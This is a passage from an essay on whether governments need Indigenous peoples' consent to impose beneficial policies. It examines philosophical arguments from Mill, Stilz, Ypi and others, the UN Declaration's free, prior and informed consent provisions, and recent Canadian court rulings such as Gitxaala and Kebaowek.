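Cobb-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some Aboriginal residents credited income management with better diets, more savings and fewer demands from relatives. Dissatisfaction was also widespread, but a government evaluation found that many people, especially women, had come to see the policy as beneficial. Like other official evaluations, it used small, non-random samples and had no data from before the policy began. The women may have been right that income management helped their own households, but such evidence can't establish its average effect.

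Noel Pearson, an Aboriginal lawyer from Hope Vale in Cape York, Queensland, was the most prominent leader to back the intervention. He had argued for years that alcohol and welfare without obligations were destroying communities that had survived much worse discrimination. He thought Aboriginal people had a right to take responsibility for their own lives, and that passive welfare took that right away. He put children's safety before objections to the intervention. Marcia Langton, an Aboriginal anthropologist, also defended the intervention for the sake of women and children living with violence.

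This argument is difficult for anyone who thinks a community's refusal should be final. The people who speak for a community may not be the ones in danger, and some may be protecting the men who cause it. A young child in danger can't wait for a long consultation. But the argument supports police and child protection much more directly than control over a grandmother's pension.

Pearson himself wanted a scheme that left responsible people alone, and his Cape York Institute designed one that began in four Queensland communities in 2008. A resident has to answer to the Family Responsibilities Commission if, for instance, their child misses too much school or a court convicts them of an offence. Respected members of the community sit on the commission with a legally trained chair. The commissioners talk to the person about the problem and can refer them to services such as counselling. If that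 fails, they can put part of the person's welfare payments under management.

A government evaluation in 2012 found that school attendance had risen sharply in Aurukun, where it had been very low, but found little clear improvement attributable to the scheme in the other three communities. Extra money and services had arrived at the same time as the scheme. The scheme also differed from the Northern Territory's in size, location and much else, so the results don't show that local design caused the better record.

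Cape York's scheme still uses compulsion. A mother whose benefits the commission restricts has not agreed to the restriction, and some residents disputed that Pearson's organisation spoke for them. But every government compels its members to do some things, and a self-governing people will too. An elder who knows the family and lives under the same rules is in a different position from a minister in Canberra, even when both restrict the same payment. The strength of this defence depends on how many people in the four communities accepted the commission's authority.

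### When outside control brings better results

In 1953 the US Congress gave state courts authority over civil disputes on some reservations and left tribal courts in charge on others. It did not require the tribes' consent until 1968, and then only for further transfers. According to *Courting Economic Development*, the two groups of reservations had similar economic conditions when the law passed, but those under state courts grew significantly more in the long run.

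The proposed explanation is that businesses and lenders avoid places where they can't predict whether a court will enforce a contract. The average gap comes from the poorest reservations with tribal courts, so having a tribal court does not necessarily make a reservation poor. Congress also chose the reservations largely by state, and some of those states may have offered better opportunities for other reasons. Even so, a measure that Congress imposed without consent seems to have made people richer.

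*Lessons in Fiscal Federalism*, by Anderson and Parker, takes a similar view of the courts but the opposite view of the land. It argues that tribal legal systems have not encouraged trade with outsiders, but that federal control of land and natural resources has held reservations back. Someone who judged self-government only by income might therefore put tribes in charge of forests and have state courts hear cases, then revise that division whenever a better study appeared.

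A tribe might reasonably refuse that offer. Its members may prefer judges who know their customs, even if that means lower incomes. If so, the income figures omit something they value, which a full count of the benefits would include. Even if a full count still favoured state courts, studies of this kind could not establish whether Congress would be entitled to impose them.

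## Arguments for requiring consent even when the benefits are real

Some reservations had faster economic growth after Congress put them under state courts without their agreement. Anyone who thinks Congress wronged them anyway needs an argument that doesn't depend on imposed policies turning out badly. Philosophers test such arguments by imagining a ruler who knows what will improve people's lives, has no selfish aims and commits no atrocities. An argument that fails against this ruler may still hold against every government that has existed.

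Some colonial reformers hoped to create something similar. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, describes the mandate system that the League of Nations set up in 1919. The system was meant to make colonial powers govern certain territories in the inhabitants' interest, and it required them to report every year to a commission that investigated and publicised abuses. The reformers wanted to end practices such as forced labour but accepted colonial rule. Stilz thinks most people would still object to a successfully reformed colonial regime, and tries to explain why.

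### Mistaken rulers and selfish rulers

The argument from misjudgement is probably the most familiar.

1. Outsiders usually know less than a people does about what is good for that people.
2. A ruler who is mistaken about this is likely to do harm.
3. A people that can refuse a policy can prevent many of these mistakes.
4. So a ruler should obtain the people's consent.

There is plenty of historical support for this. Senator Dawes thought the Cherokee needed to become more selfish, and officials in the Northern Territory set aside welfare money that many people then couldn't spend. But the argument fails against a competent ruler, because the first premise is false of such a ruler.

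Saeed (2024), in *So what's wrong with colonialism*, argues that the debate should return to epistemic injustice, the wronging of people as holders of knowledge. On this view, whether or not his plan worked, Davin arguably wronged the Cherokee representatives when he heard how they ran their own schools and then recommended no such control in Canada. That seems right, but a ruler could avoid this wrong by listening carefully and learning from what people said, and still impose the policy. The argument therefore supports a duty to consult more clearly than a duty to obtain consent.

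The argument from self-interest is about motives.

1. A ruler who does not answer to a people will tend to put its own interests first when the two conflict.
2. Such a ruler can describe almost any policy as being for the people's good.
3. A right to refuse protects the people even when the ruler is dishonest.
4. So a ruler should obtain the people's consent.

A selfish ruler can also corrupt the consent process. Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, gives the example of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Maori leaders and the British Crown. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, while the Maori text promised them the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". The argument therefore supports requiring informed consent, but it too fails when the ruler is benevolent.

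A ruler's good intentions don't always comfort the people being ruled. *Sovereignty as Trusteeship and Indigenous Peoples* (Fox-Decent and Dahlman, 2015) quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought robber barons might be better rulers than moral busybodies. A robber baron may eventually have enough, but people who torment us for our own good do it "with the approval of their own conscience". This is a good reason to fear sincere rulers who are wrong, but it doesn't apply to the imaginary ruler, who is never wrong.

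### Mill's exception

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Society may reason or plead with the person, but not compel them for their own good.

On the next page, Mill made exceptions for children and for "backward states of society", which he compared to childhood. He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if the ruler aimed to improve them and actually did so. In his view, liberty applied only once people could improve through "free and equal discussion".

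The exception follows from how Mill defended liberty. He said he was not relying on any abstract right and that utility was the final test of every ethical question. If liberty matters because it benefits people, it can be overridden wherever someone shows that despotism would benefit them more.

In *On Liberty*, Mill accepted despotic rule only if the ruler both intended to improve the people and succeeded, and only until persuasion could work. The Cherokee had been running public schools for seventeen years when the book appeared. Augustine Shingwauk travelled to Toronto to ask for a school. Since people like these were already seeking improvements, it is hard to see why they needed to be compelled, even on Mill's terms.

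Colonial governments also contradicted themselves about this capacity. Fox-Decent and Dahlman trace the contradiction to Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, who held that Indigenous Americans were rational enough to own their land but unfit to run a proper state. In 1837 a British parliamentary committee recommended against further treaties with tribes under British sovereignty, because treaties implied that the tribes had some sovereignty of their own. Crown officials kept making them because they needed land. If a government thinks a chief is competent to cede land, it can't easily claim that he is unfit to decide about a school.

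Correcting Mill's facts still leaves his test in place, and a people might fail it. Whoever administers the test can also abuse it. Fox-Decent and Dahlman quote the legal historian Martti Koskenniemi on how European powers judged who was civilised. To become an equal, a community had to accept Europe as its master, but accepting a master proved that it was not an equal. An honest examiner wouldn't set this trap, so objecting only to dishonest examiners would still allow a competent and benevolent ruler to govern any people that failed.

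### Benefits that lose value when imposed

The argument from coercion concerns the benefit itself.

1. Part of the value of some goods comes from choosing them or making them oneself.
2. Imposing such a good destroys that part of its value.
3. So a ruler who wants a people to have the whole good must seek its agreement.

Stilz defends a version of the first premise. People are "takers" of their political institutions, who benefit from safety and services, but also "makers", who want to decide together how to live. Even the most competent ruler cannot satisfy that second interest by giving people a constitution, because they would not have written it themselves.

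This argument works against the ideal ruler, but it does not apply to every good. Clean water is just as clean if nobody asked for it, and a diploma can help its owner get a job even if the government forced her to attend school.

The argument also gives a ruler less reason to accept a refusal than it might seem to. Suppose a people's lives would rate 5 out of 10 under its present courts, 9 if it adopted new courts itself and 7 if outsiders imposed them. Imposing the courts destroys half the gain, which is a good reason to ask first. But if the people refuses, the ruler can still raise the rating from 5 to 7 by overruling it.

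### The standing to decide

To explain why the ruler should take no for an answer, we need an argument about authority.

1. Being able to benefit a people does not by itself give an outsider authority over it.
2. Imposing a policy on a people for its own good means claiming that authority.
3. Subjecting a people to authority one doesn't have wrongs its members, even if they gain from the policy.
4. So an outsider who imposes a benefit without consent wrongs them.

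This argument doesn't depend on the ruler being mistaken or selfish. The size of the benefit doesn't matter either, except perhaps in deciding whether some other consideration outweighs the wrong.

Ypi supports the first premise with an analogy in which your parents force you to marry a man who drinks and bullies you. Later they regret it, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, kinder and better looking. The second husband is an improvement, but your parents have again denied you a say in whom you marry. Ypi argues that people should likewise establish a shared political association on equal terms, and that colonisers violate this ideal even when their rule is benign.

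She thinks groups that come into contact have a duty to set up fair political relations, and that a group that refuses a fair offer may be acting wrongly. The other side may put moral pressure on it but may not force it to agree. A people can therefore have a right to refuse even when it has no good reason to.

Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argue that colonialism's fundamental wrong is the denial of autonomy. A reply, *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), objects that Ypi, Stilz and others were asking a different question: what makes colonialism wrong in itself. An answer to either question would support the argument from standing, as long as the wrong it identifies remains when the ruler governs well.

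### Sorting the historical cases

The table sorts cases from earlier sections by whether the people agreed and whether they benefited.

| | Benefit | Little benefit, or net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Cherokee public schools; tribal forestry under contract | The school Chief Shingwauk asked for (doubtful) |
| No consent | Canadian residential schools from the 1930s (doubtful); state courts on some reservations after 1953 (doubtful) | Allotment; the start of income management in the Northern Territory |

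The best test of the argument from standing would be cases in which a people gained from a policy they had not agreed to. These belong in the lower left, which has only two cases, both doubtful. To belong there clearly, a policy would have to leave a people better off overall, after counting their losses, than they could otherwise have been.

Feir estimates that the Canadian schools increased graduation and employment, but these gains don't establish a net benefit. The evidence on the state courts covers income and includes little about whether people thought the judges treated them fairly.

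The record may understate how often imposed measures did some good, because inquiries investigate policies that people complain about, and historians may overlook measures that drew no complaints. Even so, governments promised benefits of this kind for more than a century, and clear successes are remarkably hard to find. That is strong evidence for the argument from misjudgement, but it doesn't confirm the argument from standing, which is about what would be true if the promised benefits had been delivered.

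The cell for consent without benefit has a similar problem. Shingwauk wanted a school for his people, but he had not agreed to everything that later happened there. If a government changes a project after people agree to it, we can learn little from a bad result about what happens when people get what they chose.

### A peaceful takeover of Canada

Because there are so few real cases, philosophers rely on invented ones. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini (2015) imagines that Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without its consent. Sweden governs reasonably justly, protects civil liberties, provides good social services and gives everyone an equal vote. Many people feel that Sweden has still done something wrong, and Valentini asks who exactly has a complaint.

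Canada's rule isn't colonial just because individual Canadians never consented to it. Hardly anyone consents to their government. Most Norwegians never agreed to be governed by Norway, and by that standard every decent democracy would be colonial. Nor does a police officer who stops an assault need the attacker's permission.

The complaint might instead belong to Canada as a group with a will of its own. Valentini replies that groups matter morally only because of what they do for individuals. Otherwise a tyranny could have a valid complaint about a takeover that its own subjects wanted.

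Valentini sketches two possible responses without choosing between them. The first is that the feeling about Sweden is a mistake. Real takeovers are usually violent and greedy, so people rightly support a general rule against them, and then react the same way to the harmless imaginary case. The second is that the takeover does wrong Canadians, perhaps because, as Stilz argues, people have an interest in living under institutions they see as their own creation. The first response is a serious challenge to the argument from standing, because it explains our reaction without assuming that a people has any authority.

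Renzo (2019) argues in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* that the individuals and the group both have a complaint. Suppose a couple disagree about how to raise their children, and a stranger forces them to do what the father prefers. The father gets his way but still has a complaint, because he wanted to decide with his wife. In the same way, members of a political community can have an interest in deciding things together, and someone who takes that decision away wrongs each of them. Renzo notes that van Wietmarschen, in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018), also denies that we must choose between the individuals and the group, but on different grounds.

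Most Norwegians never consented to join their political community, but they vote, pay taxes and generally accept that they are governing themselves together. Renzo thinks this shows that people can belong to a community willingly without having formally agreed to join it. Most Algerians under French rule, by contrast, rejected membership of the French political community.

Renzo and Valentini also disagree about whether colonialism is wrong in a way that other takeovers are not. Renzo thinks a good account must distinguish colonialism from annexation, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. This disagreement hardly matters for the question of consent, because a people that an outsider has overruled still has a complaint even if annexed peoples have the same one.

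It is more worrying that both recognise a group's claim only if the group is reasonably just. Valentini thinks many colonised peoples probably did not meet that standard, though she adds that their colonisers didn't either, and denies that this made the colonised uncivilised. Still, the condition could bring back Mill's exception under another name, with colonisers again deciding who meets it.

The best reply is that a community's failure to give all its members a say does not entitle outsiders to decide for them. If a council bars women from voting, the women have a claim to vote, but it doesn't follow that a foreign ministry may choose their children's school. Ypi similarly argues that people whose own leaders deny them a voice do not gain one when outsiders annex them without asking.

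### Consent within a state that nobody agreed to

Canada and the United States already govern the peoples whose consent they might seek, and some writers want to justify this by treating the state as a trustee. A trustee holds power for someone else's benefit, which sounds much like what Davin had in mind. Fox-Decent and Dahlman accept that European powers used the idea to dominate people, and they note that the legal scholar Evan Criddle has also warned about its paternalism.

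Some defenders of trusteeship think it can avoid paternalism if Indigenous peoples share in making the law. A state would need a people's consent to large projects on that people's land, would have to justify other interference, and would answer to an independent court. This is an improvement, but the state stops being paternalistic only where the people can refuse. If it may consult them, hear their refusal and go ahead for their own good, it is still deciding for them.

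Fox-Decent and Dahlman also draw on Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights on liberal grounds, to argue that nobody can reasonably ask people to give up the institutions that shape their culture and sense of place. They compare the loss to a bereavement, which explains why assimilation is such a heavy demand. But the explanation may weaken if assimilation succeeds, because grandchildren who never knew the institutions may not miss them. The argument from standing doesn't depend on how attached people are to a particular custom, so it also protects a people that wants to change.

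Several Indigenous theorists think liberals like Kymlicka concede too much to the state. In *This Is Not a Peace Pipe* (2006), the Anishinaabe philosopher Dale Turner objects that such theories take the state's sovereignty for granted, and that Indigenous people must explain their rights in the language of the courts that will judge them. Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argues in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) that a state that grants recognition on its own terms keeps the colonial relationship going. Audra Simpson's *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014) describes Mohawks at Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, who refuse Canadian and American citizenship. They deny that Canada has the authority to decide what question is put to them, which goes further than voting no in a Canadian procedure.

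Beales (2021), in *Can Free, Prior and Informed Consent Support Reconciliation*, distinguishes two views of consent. Indigenous peoples generally favour the view that it follows from self-determination, while states prefer to treat it as a feature of multicultural democracy. On the states' view, a government seeks consent to include a minority in its decisions, whereas on the self-determination view it does so because some of those decisions were never its own to make. The argument from standing supports the self-determination view, but does not settle how a state should act where its authority is disputed.

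### Children, dissenters and emergencies

Children can't consent as adults can, so somebody has to decide for them, but this doesn't settle who should. When the father at Kuper Island tried to take his daughter home in 1904, he was disputing the government's right to decide, and the immaturity of six-year-olds doesn't answer that objection.

Ordinary states also overrule parents about schooling. Ypi compares citizens born into a state to children in a family, who don't choose it but will one day help to run it, and colonial subjects to people in a forced marriage. Compulsory schooling is easier to defend when parents share in making the law and children will inherit that power. Canada's enfranchisement policy, however, offered Indigenous people equal citizenship only if they gave up their legal status as Indians.

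A harder problem is that group rights can strengthen the men who speak for the group, as the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). An outsider who respects the group's decision may be helping those men control its women. Mill had raised the general difficulty in *On Liberty*, where he warned that "self-government" in practice means the government "of each by all the rest".

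One reply is to change how the group decides, for example by making sure women take part in the negotiations. Another is to offer the benefit to individuals. If some women in a community want part of their welfare payments protected from relatives who demand money, a government can let them sign up without imposing the scheme on their neighbours. This won't work for measures such as an alcohol ban, which individuals can't adopt one at a time. In such cases the majority may have to decide, as it does elsewhere, within limits that protect each member's basic rights.

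Renzo concedes that people who don't want to make decisions with the rest of their community have no special interest in its independence. They can still complain of violence or theft, but an outsider who overrules the community doesn't deprive them of a shared decision they valued. So the same policy could wrong most members of a people in a way that it doesn't wrong others.

It also follows that a people's consent isn't always enough. If a council agrees to a mine that will poison one family's well, the family still has its own complaint against the council and the mining company.

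Urgent danger is an easier case in principle. A police officer who rescues a child from a violent uncle doesn't need the uncle's consent or the council's, because she is protecting the child. Mill's principle allows this, and the argument from standing should too.

The difficulty comes when a government uses the emergency to justify more than the rescue. Ypi allows that people in desperate need may sometimes use another group's resources without permission, but says they can't build legitimate institutions on that basis. A similar limit seems reasonable for emergencies. The government may do what the danger requires and should then seek agreement for anything it wants to keep.

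### Approval after the fact

A government's prediction that people will later thank it for a policy is much less reassuring when the policy is designed to change the values by which they will judge it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin discussed a similar prediction in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, where he described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom. That is a sensible way to think about making a child brush her teeth, but toothbrushing is not meant to change the values by which she will judge it.

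Renzo compares colonial rule to hypnosis. A hypnotised person still makes decisions, but she isn't their sole author, because someone else has interfered with how she decides. Renzo is writing about control over a people's collective decisions, but the comparison also fits some schools. If staff teach a girl that her grandmother's way of life is shameful, her later approval of the school is partly a result of that teaching.

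The comparison with hypnosis can be taken too far. Every upbringing, including one by her grandmother, shapes what a child values. It would be insulting to tell former pupils who valued their schooling that they had been hypnotised. Peter Kelly, who went to an industrial school, could say which parts had done him good.

In a hypothetical case, officials send one of two sisters to a boarding school, where she learns English and a trade, while the other stays home and grows up speaking Cree. At forty, each prefers the childhood she had. Both may be thinking clearly. But if either upbringing would have led the sister who had it to approve of it, their approval can't show which upbringing was better, let alone who had the right to choose.

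People's approval of a policy is better evidence when they know how it shaped them and still have a real alternative. A woman who speaks both languages, has lived in both communities and knows why officials sent her away can compare the two lives in a way that neither sister can. A policy that destroys the alternative removes the best evidence about whether people would have chosen the policy. Regret calls for the same caution, since the sister at home might have pitied herself if she had grown up wanting what her sister had.

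Even well-informed approval has limits. The sister who went away can forgive the officials for what they did to her, but not on behalf of her parents, who lost a daughter for ten years. Her people can also accept the institutions they now live under without accepting how those institutions began. Ypi thinks a past injustice can be superseded if later arrangements really follow the wronged group's will. The present relationship would then be acceptable, though the original imposition would still have been wrong.

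### The consent claim that survives

The most defensible version of the claim is that when a people has its own way of making collective decisions, outsiders should not impose a policy on its institutions, its land or the upbringing of its children merely because the policy would benefit its members. This is narrower than a veto over everything. Protecting someone's basic rights can justify acting without consent, but only as far as that protection requires. A people's agreement doesn't entitle its leaders to violate the rights of members who object.

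It is less certain how much weight the claim should carry. Stilz thinks a group with several grievances has a very strong case for self-determination. If a group is treated justly and can vote but is persistently alienated from the state, she thinks its interest is weaker and may not justify very heavy burdens on others. Stilz is writing about redrawing political boundaries, but the same caution makes sense for individual policies. A people's authority over its schools seems to deserve some weight, but not enough to justify every burden on others, however heavy.

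The claim implies that outsiders must sometimes let a band turn down a good high school, even if they could force the school on it and its children end up poorer as a result. Outsiders can still argue, offer money or help individual families who want to send their children elsewhere. Someone who finds it intolerable to let the band refuse will probably reject the argument from standing, and no experiment would prove them wrong.

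Someone who thinks the feeling about Sweden is a mistake still has reason to support a blanket consent rule against takeovers because, as Valentini points out, real ones are likely to be violent and predatory. That person and Ypi could therefore vote for the same law, and would disagree about it only if a ruler's record were good enough to justify an exception.

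## What treaties, declarations and courts require

Anyone who drafts a consent rule has to decide what a government may do after a people refuses. The answer in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples depends on the measure, and some of the wording is ambiguous enough that courts still disagree about it.

### The declaration's answers to the old policies

Article 3 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination (United Nations, 2008). The table lists the other articles most relevant to the old policies, and those that cover new laws and projects.

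| Measure | Article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removing children | 7(2) | No forcible removal of a people's children to another group |
| Assimilation | 8 | No forced assimilation; states must prevent it and provide redress |
| Moving people off their land | 10 | No relocation without FPIC and agreed compensation |
| Schooling | 14 | Peoples may set up and control their own schools, in their own languages |
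| New laws and official measures | 19 | Consultation "in order to obtain" FPIC |
| Land already lost | 28 | Redress for land taken without FPIC, by returning it or, failing that, by fair compensation |
| Hazardous waste | 29(2) | Effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or dumps it without FPIC |
| Mines, dams and other projects | 32(2) | Consultation "in order to obtain" consent before approval |

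Articles 7 and 8 have no exception for well-meant policies. Under Article 8, states must prevent any action that has the "aim or effect" of depriving a people of its integrity as a distinct people. Neither Pratt's sincerity nor a claim that good schooling had accidentally caused a language to die out would therefore be a defence. The Genocide Convention, by contrast, applies only if someone intends to destroy the group.

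Article 22 still requires a state to protect children from violence. A social worker who moves a girl from a violent home to her aunt's house on the same reserve has not transferred her to another group.

Article 14 also gives Indigenous children a right to every level of state education without discrimination. If a band wants its own school, the government still can't bar the band's children from the public high school.

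The articles differ most in how they treat refusal. Article 10 prohibits relocation without consent, and Article 29 is nearly as strict about hazardous waste. Articles 19 and 32 instead require states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. This wording leaves unclear whether a state that has honestly sought consent and failed to get it may go ahead.

The drafting history favours the weaker interpretation. Under a 1994 draft, states "shall obtain" consent before adopting measures that affect Indigenous peoples. Governments then negotiated for more than a decade, and the final text has the softer phrase. Supporters of the stronger interpretation can reply that the requirement to seek consent before adopting a measure would achieve little if the answer made no difference.

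Convention 169, the ILO treaty of 1989, requires consent to relocation, but a government that can't obtain it may go ahead after a legal procedure such as a public inquiry. Article 10 of the declaration introduced a stricter rule, with no such exception. Unlike the declaration, the convention is legally binding, but only on the countries that ratified it, which are mostly in Latin America. Canada, the United States and Australia have not ratified it.

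Article 46 allows limits on any right in the declaration if the limits are non-discriminatory and "strictly necessary" to protect other people's rights and meet the most compelling requirements of a democratic society. Article 30 sets a lower standard for military activities on Indigenous land, which a "relevant public interest" can justify even without the people's agreement.

### What happens after a refusal

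Suppose a government wants to build a road to a remote community. The road would cut the journey to hospital from six hours to two, but would run through the community's main hunting ground. The government consults honestly and offers to change the route, but the community still refuses.

On one reading of FPIC, the government may now build the road because it has met its obligation to negotiate in good faith. James Anaya, who became the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights in 2008, is often cited for this view. In a 2009 report that the Federal Court of Canada later quoted, he denied that Indigenous peoples have a general "veto power" and called consent "the objective of consultations".

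The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012). Ecuador had let an oil company explore the land of the Sarayaku, a Kichwa people in the Amazon, without consulting them. The company left more than a tonne of explosives from its seismic surveys in the ground. The Court ruled that Ecuador should have consulted the Sarayaku in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement, and could not leave this to the company. Because Ecuador had not consulted them, the Court did not have to decide whether it could have ignored a refusal.

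On a second reading, the requirement becomes stricter as the impact becomes more severe. The government may need consent to put the road through the hunting ground, but perhaps only has to consult about a route that avoids it. The same court had adopted a rule of this kind in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), a case about logging and mining that Suriname had allowed on Saramaka land. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest, and the court gave them the same protection as Indigenous peoples. It ruled that the state had to consult them early about any development plan, and also obtain their consent to large projects with a major impact on their territory.

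To explain why, the Court quoted Rodolfo Stavenhagen, an earlier UN rapporteur, who had observed that the authorities behind such projects often fail to understand or foresee the social changes the projects will cause. This is a form of the argument from misjudgement.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights used the same rule in its 2009 decision on the Endorois, a herding people whom Kenya had evicted from land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. The Commission also held that a state violates the right to development if it fails either to improve people's lives or to give them a real share in choosing the development. This is close to the view that consent is owed even when the benefits are real. However, the Commission can only recommend remedies, and Kenya was slow to act on them.

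The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also supports a sliding scale. It wrote in a 2018 study that a state needs consent if a measure is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources. It cited the same 2009 report by Anaya, but relied on the paragraph after the one about vetoes, where Anaya described a "strong presumption" against going ahead without consent when the impact is significant. Supporters of both the good-faith reading and the sliding scale can therefore cite Anaya.

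The difficulty with a sliding scale is deciding who measures the impact. A ministry that wants the road will tend to call the road's effects minor and conclude that it only has to consult. The Expert Mechanism recommends starting with the people's view of the impact and giving them a major role in the assessment. But if a major threat requires consent and the community can classify the road as one, the community has something very close to a veto.

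On the veto reading, the community's refusal stops the road whatever the government's reasons. When New Zealand voted against the declaration in 2007, one of its government's reasons was that the text implied a veto over a democratic legislature. Supporters of FPIC mostly avoid the word "veto", but the argument for this reading is that a government is asking for the community's cooperation, not its consent, if it will build the road whatever the answer.

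In some countries, the law lets Indigenous peoples veto particular measures. According to the Expert Mechanism, Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent for measures that involve displacement or toxic waste, or that put a group's existence at risk. A 1976 Australian law lets traditional owners in the Northern Territory refuse mineral exploration on Aboriginal land, although the national government can override a refusal by declaring that the national interest requires the exploration.

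The Expert Mechanism warns that a state that proceeds after Indigenous peoples refuse consent enters a "legal grey area" and should expect challenges in court, though it stops short of recognizing an unconditional veto. Canadian courts have issued an unusually full set of rulings that suggest how such challenges might go.

### Canada's scale of consultation

Section 35 of Canada's 1982 constitution protects existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. Proving such a right in court can take decades, during which a government could allow a company to log or mine the disputed land. The Supreme Court of Canada addressed this problem in *Haida Nation* (2004). British Columbia had transferred a licence to log forests that the Haida claimed, though they had not yet proved their claim.

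The Court held that a government has to consult before making a decision that might harm a claimed right. How much it has to consult depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak and the possible harm is minor, the government may only need to notify the group, share information and discuss any concerns.

When a group's claim is strong and the harm would be serious, the government may have to give the group a formal part in the decision and then explain in writing how its concerns affected the result. Even then, the group can't stop the project by refusing consent. The Court described the task as "a process of balancing interests, of give and take".

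A group that proves title has a much stronger position. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court declared Aboriginal title to a specific territory for the first time, in a dispute that began with a logging licence in 1983. The Court ruled that title includes control of the land, so a government that wants to use the land must obtain the owners' consent. If they refuse, the government can go ahead only if it justifies the intrusion under a three-part test.

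1. It must have consulted the group and accommodated its concerns where appropriate.
2. It must have a "compelling and substantial" objective.
3. It must respect its fiduciary duty to the group, a duty like a trustee's. The intrusion has to serve the objective, go no further than necessary, and bring benefits that are in proportion to the harm. It also can't deprive future generations of much of the land's benefit.

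The Court repeated a list of valid objectives from an earlier case that includes mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and the general economic development of British Columbia's interior. The list also includes settling outside populations to support those aims, which was the purpose of much nineteenth-century policy. A government still has to show that a particular project meets the other conditions. Anaya, by contrast, argued that commercial gain or raising revenue is never a valid reason to override a refusal.

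The Federal Court compared the two standards in 2025 and also thought that Article 46 of the declaration appeared stricter, so it mattered whether Canadian officials have to follow the declaration.

### Whether the declaration binds Canadian officials

A 2021 Canadian law affirms the declaration as a "source for the interpretation of Canadian law", as the law firm BLG (2026) notes. In a 2024 ruling on Indigenous child welfare, the Supreme Court wrote that this law had incorporated the declaration into the country's "positive law", meaning the law in force. Lower courts then disagreed about the legal effect of that statement.

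*Gitxaala*, the British Columbia case, concerned mining claims. The province let people register claims on Crown land automatically, without first consulting anyone who might have rights there. By September 2022, the core territory of the Ehattesaht, on Vancouver Island, had 123 claims, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation*. The Ehattesaht and the Gitxaała, a nation from the province's north coast, challenged the system.

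The First Nations had won part of their case at trial, where the judge found that the province had breached its duty to consult. But he held that British Columbia's 2019 law on the declaration had not put the declaration into effect. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal disagreed, two judges to one. The majority held that the 2019 law gave the declaration immediate legal effect and let courts decide whether other provincial laws were consistent with it. The dissenting judge thought the legislature had left the question of consistency to the government.

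The ruling is quite narrow on consent, although OKT Law (2025) called it an important victory for Indigenous groups. McCarthy Tétrault's *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP* (2026) explains that the majority found the system inconsistent with Article 32 because it involved no consultation. The judges did not say how much consultation would be enough, and they noted that the international status of FPIC was still under debate. They also thought the declaration's articles carried different weight. Some might state binding rules, while others set minimum standards or express aspirations that leave governments more flexibility.

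The provincial government tried several times to amend or pause key parts of its 2019 law but failed, according to CFJC Today. It also appealed, and National Magazine's *Supreme Court to hear appeal on UNDRIP’s reach in domestic law* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to take the case. The court will probably hear it in 2027, according to Torys' *Kebaowek* (2026).

*Kebaowek* directly tested Article 29 of the declaration, which covers hazardous waste and requires consent outright. Canada's nuclear regulator had approved a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario, on land that the government took in the 1940s without any surrender by its Indigenous owners. The Kebaowek First Nation argued that the regulator should have considered the declaration, including Article 29. The First Nation had asked for hearings in its own community and for more than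 ten minutes to speak, and the regulator's staff had not acted on its suggestions.

Waste at Chalk River does not meet modern storage standards, and the Federal Court accepted that the new site would store it better. But in February 2025 the court ruled for the Kebaowek and ordered more consultation, this time with the consent standard in mind. It did not require the regulator to obtain their consent. Although Article 29 has some of the declaration's strictest wording, the court described FPIC as "a right to a robust process" that does not guarantee an outcome.

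The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed even this ruling on 16 October 2026. Its main reason was that the 2021 law only creates a framework for putting the declaration into effect later. Cassels, the law firm that represented the winning side, quotes the court's argument that a framework would be unnecessary if the law had already implemented the declaration. The court also held that the regulator is not the "Government of Canada", which the 2021 law makes responsible for bringing federal law into line with the declaration.

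A reasonable reply to the argument about the framework is that Parliament also wrote into the 2021 law that nothing in it delays the declaration's application in Canadian law, a clause the Federal Court had relied on. On this view, courts can use the declaration to interpret existing duties while the government revises its statutes. The Federal Court of Appeal could still distinguish *Gitxaala*, because British Columbia has a clause requiring judges to interpret provincial laws consistently with the declaration, and federal law has no equivalent clause.

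The appeal judges placed the duty to consult the Kebaowek at the low end of the Haida scale. They noted that no title claim covered the site and that the project would have no new effects beyond those of the original taking. JFK Law's *UNDRIP's Promise Deferred* (2026) objects that this lets an old dispossession weaken a people's protection today. The Kebaowek cannot show that the waste site would disrupt their use of the land, because the government has kept them off it for about 80 years.

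The judges also suggested that Articles 29 and 32 might cover only land that Indigenous peoples now possess. JFK Law stresses that the judges did not decide the point. If later courts agree with the suggestion, a state could approve a project on land it had already taken from Indigenous peoples without seeking their consent, though Article 28 would still provide for redress.

The Kebaowek had 60 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear a further appeal. The developer faces another obstacle because the Federal Court of Appeal ruled against it in a separate case about species at risk and sent the matter back to the minister, according to Persaud in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*.

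### Who decides about children

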